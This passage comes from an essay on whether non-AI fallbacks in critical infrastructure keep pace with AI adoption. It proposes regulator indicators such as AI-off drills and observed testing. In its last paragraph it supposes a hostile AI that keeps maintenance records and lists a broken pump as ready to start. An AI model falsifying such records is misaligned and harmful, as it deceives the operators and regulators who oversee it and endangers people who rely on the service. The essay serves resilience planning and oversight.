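A shared fallback can disappear for reasons unrelated to AI. British telephone companies, for example, are moving landlines onto the internet, and BT plans to close the old network in January 2027. A traditional corded phone drew its power from the telephone exchange, so it usually worked in a power cut. The new service needs electricity at the customer's end. For people who depend on a landline, Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, expects companies to provide a way of calling the emergency services for at least an hour during a power cut. After the 2025 blackout, Spain took more than ten hours to restore half of its electricity demand. A water company that planned to direct its crews by landline during a blackout would need radios or bigger batteries.

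The FAA's radio beacons are ageing in a similar way, even though the agency decided to keep a minimum network. Any list of fallbacks should therefore include those that other organisations own and may soon retire.

### Which is moving faster?

Software can spread far faster than the fallbacks that would replace it. Anthropic's programme for protecting critical software roughly quadrupled its number of partners in two months. The EU's duties on high-risk AI will start 40 months after the AI Act came into force, unless lawmakers postpone them again. A company might need a year to hire and train crews, and it may replace control equipment only once every 20 years.

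But slow replacement also delays AI. A plant that keeps its controllers for 20 years keeps their start buttons too, and it is hard to add AI to a controller that has no room for it. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, also advises against using AI to correct faults in any but the least demanding safety functions. Certification takes time because engineers have to show how a system behaves in conditions it may never have met. These are good reasons to expect closed-loop AI to spread slowly in nuclear plants and in the equipment that protects power lines.

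These reasons for confidence are weaker for everything above the controllers. A company can add an AI that forecasts demand or plans repairs without changing its pumps, then dismiss the people who did that work. The old equipment would still run, but there might be nobody left who knows what settings to choose. Suppliers can also add AI to existing products through an update. The nine security agencies try to address this in their advice on AI in OT by having operators ask about it.

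On this evidence, fallbacks are probably keeping pace in the slowest-changing and most heavily regulated control systems, where AI is barely used. They are probably falling behind in planning, maintenance and software security. Banking is in between, because it is adopting AI quickly but has binding limits on disruption. The judgement about utilities is the least certain, because it is based on how slowly the industry usually changes, not on a count of working fallbacks.

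A fallback is also hard to restore once it has been removed. A company can take out a control panel in an afternoon, but it may have to wait until the next refurbishment to put one back, and by then the last person who knew how to use it may have retired.

### Measuring whether fallbacks keep up

Regulators could settle much of this uncertainty by collecting a few figures from every operator. For a waterworks, a useful set might be:

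| Indicator | How to measure it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the service that can run for 72 hours without AI | AI-off drill at high demand | Below the minimum service, or falling |
| Date of the last full test | Day when staff last switched off every AI at once | More than a year ago |
| Time to regain control | Drill | Longer than the reservoir can last |
| Staff who have run the plant by hand in the past year | Training records | Too few to fill every shift |
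| Sites with working manual controls | Inspection under full load | Falls as the company replaces equipment |
| Uses of AI with no tested fallback | The operator's list of AI systems | Any in a vital service |

Seventy-two hours is long enough to drain most batteries and force several changes of shift, but short enough to test every year.

The date matters because a test result becomes less reliable with age. Suppose one waterworks restored 90% of its service in a drill four years ago, and another restored 70% last month. If each fallback develops a disabling fault once every five years on average, and nobody has checked either since its drill, the first has about a 45% chance of still working and the second about 98%. The expected service is then about 40% at the first and 69% at the second.

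Companies would have an incentive to choose an easy day for the drill, so the regulator should choose the date and send an observer. It could publish totals for a region without naming the weakest sites, since naming them would help an attacker. Somebody should also check the figures against the equipment, because a hostile AI that kept the maintenance records could list a broken pump as ready to start.
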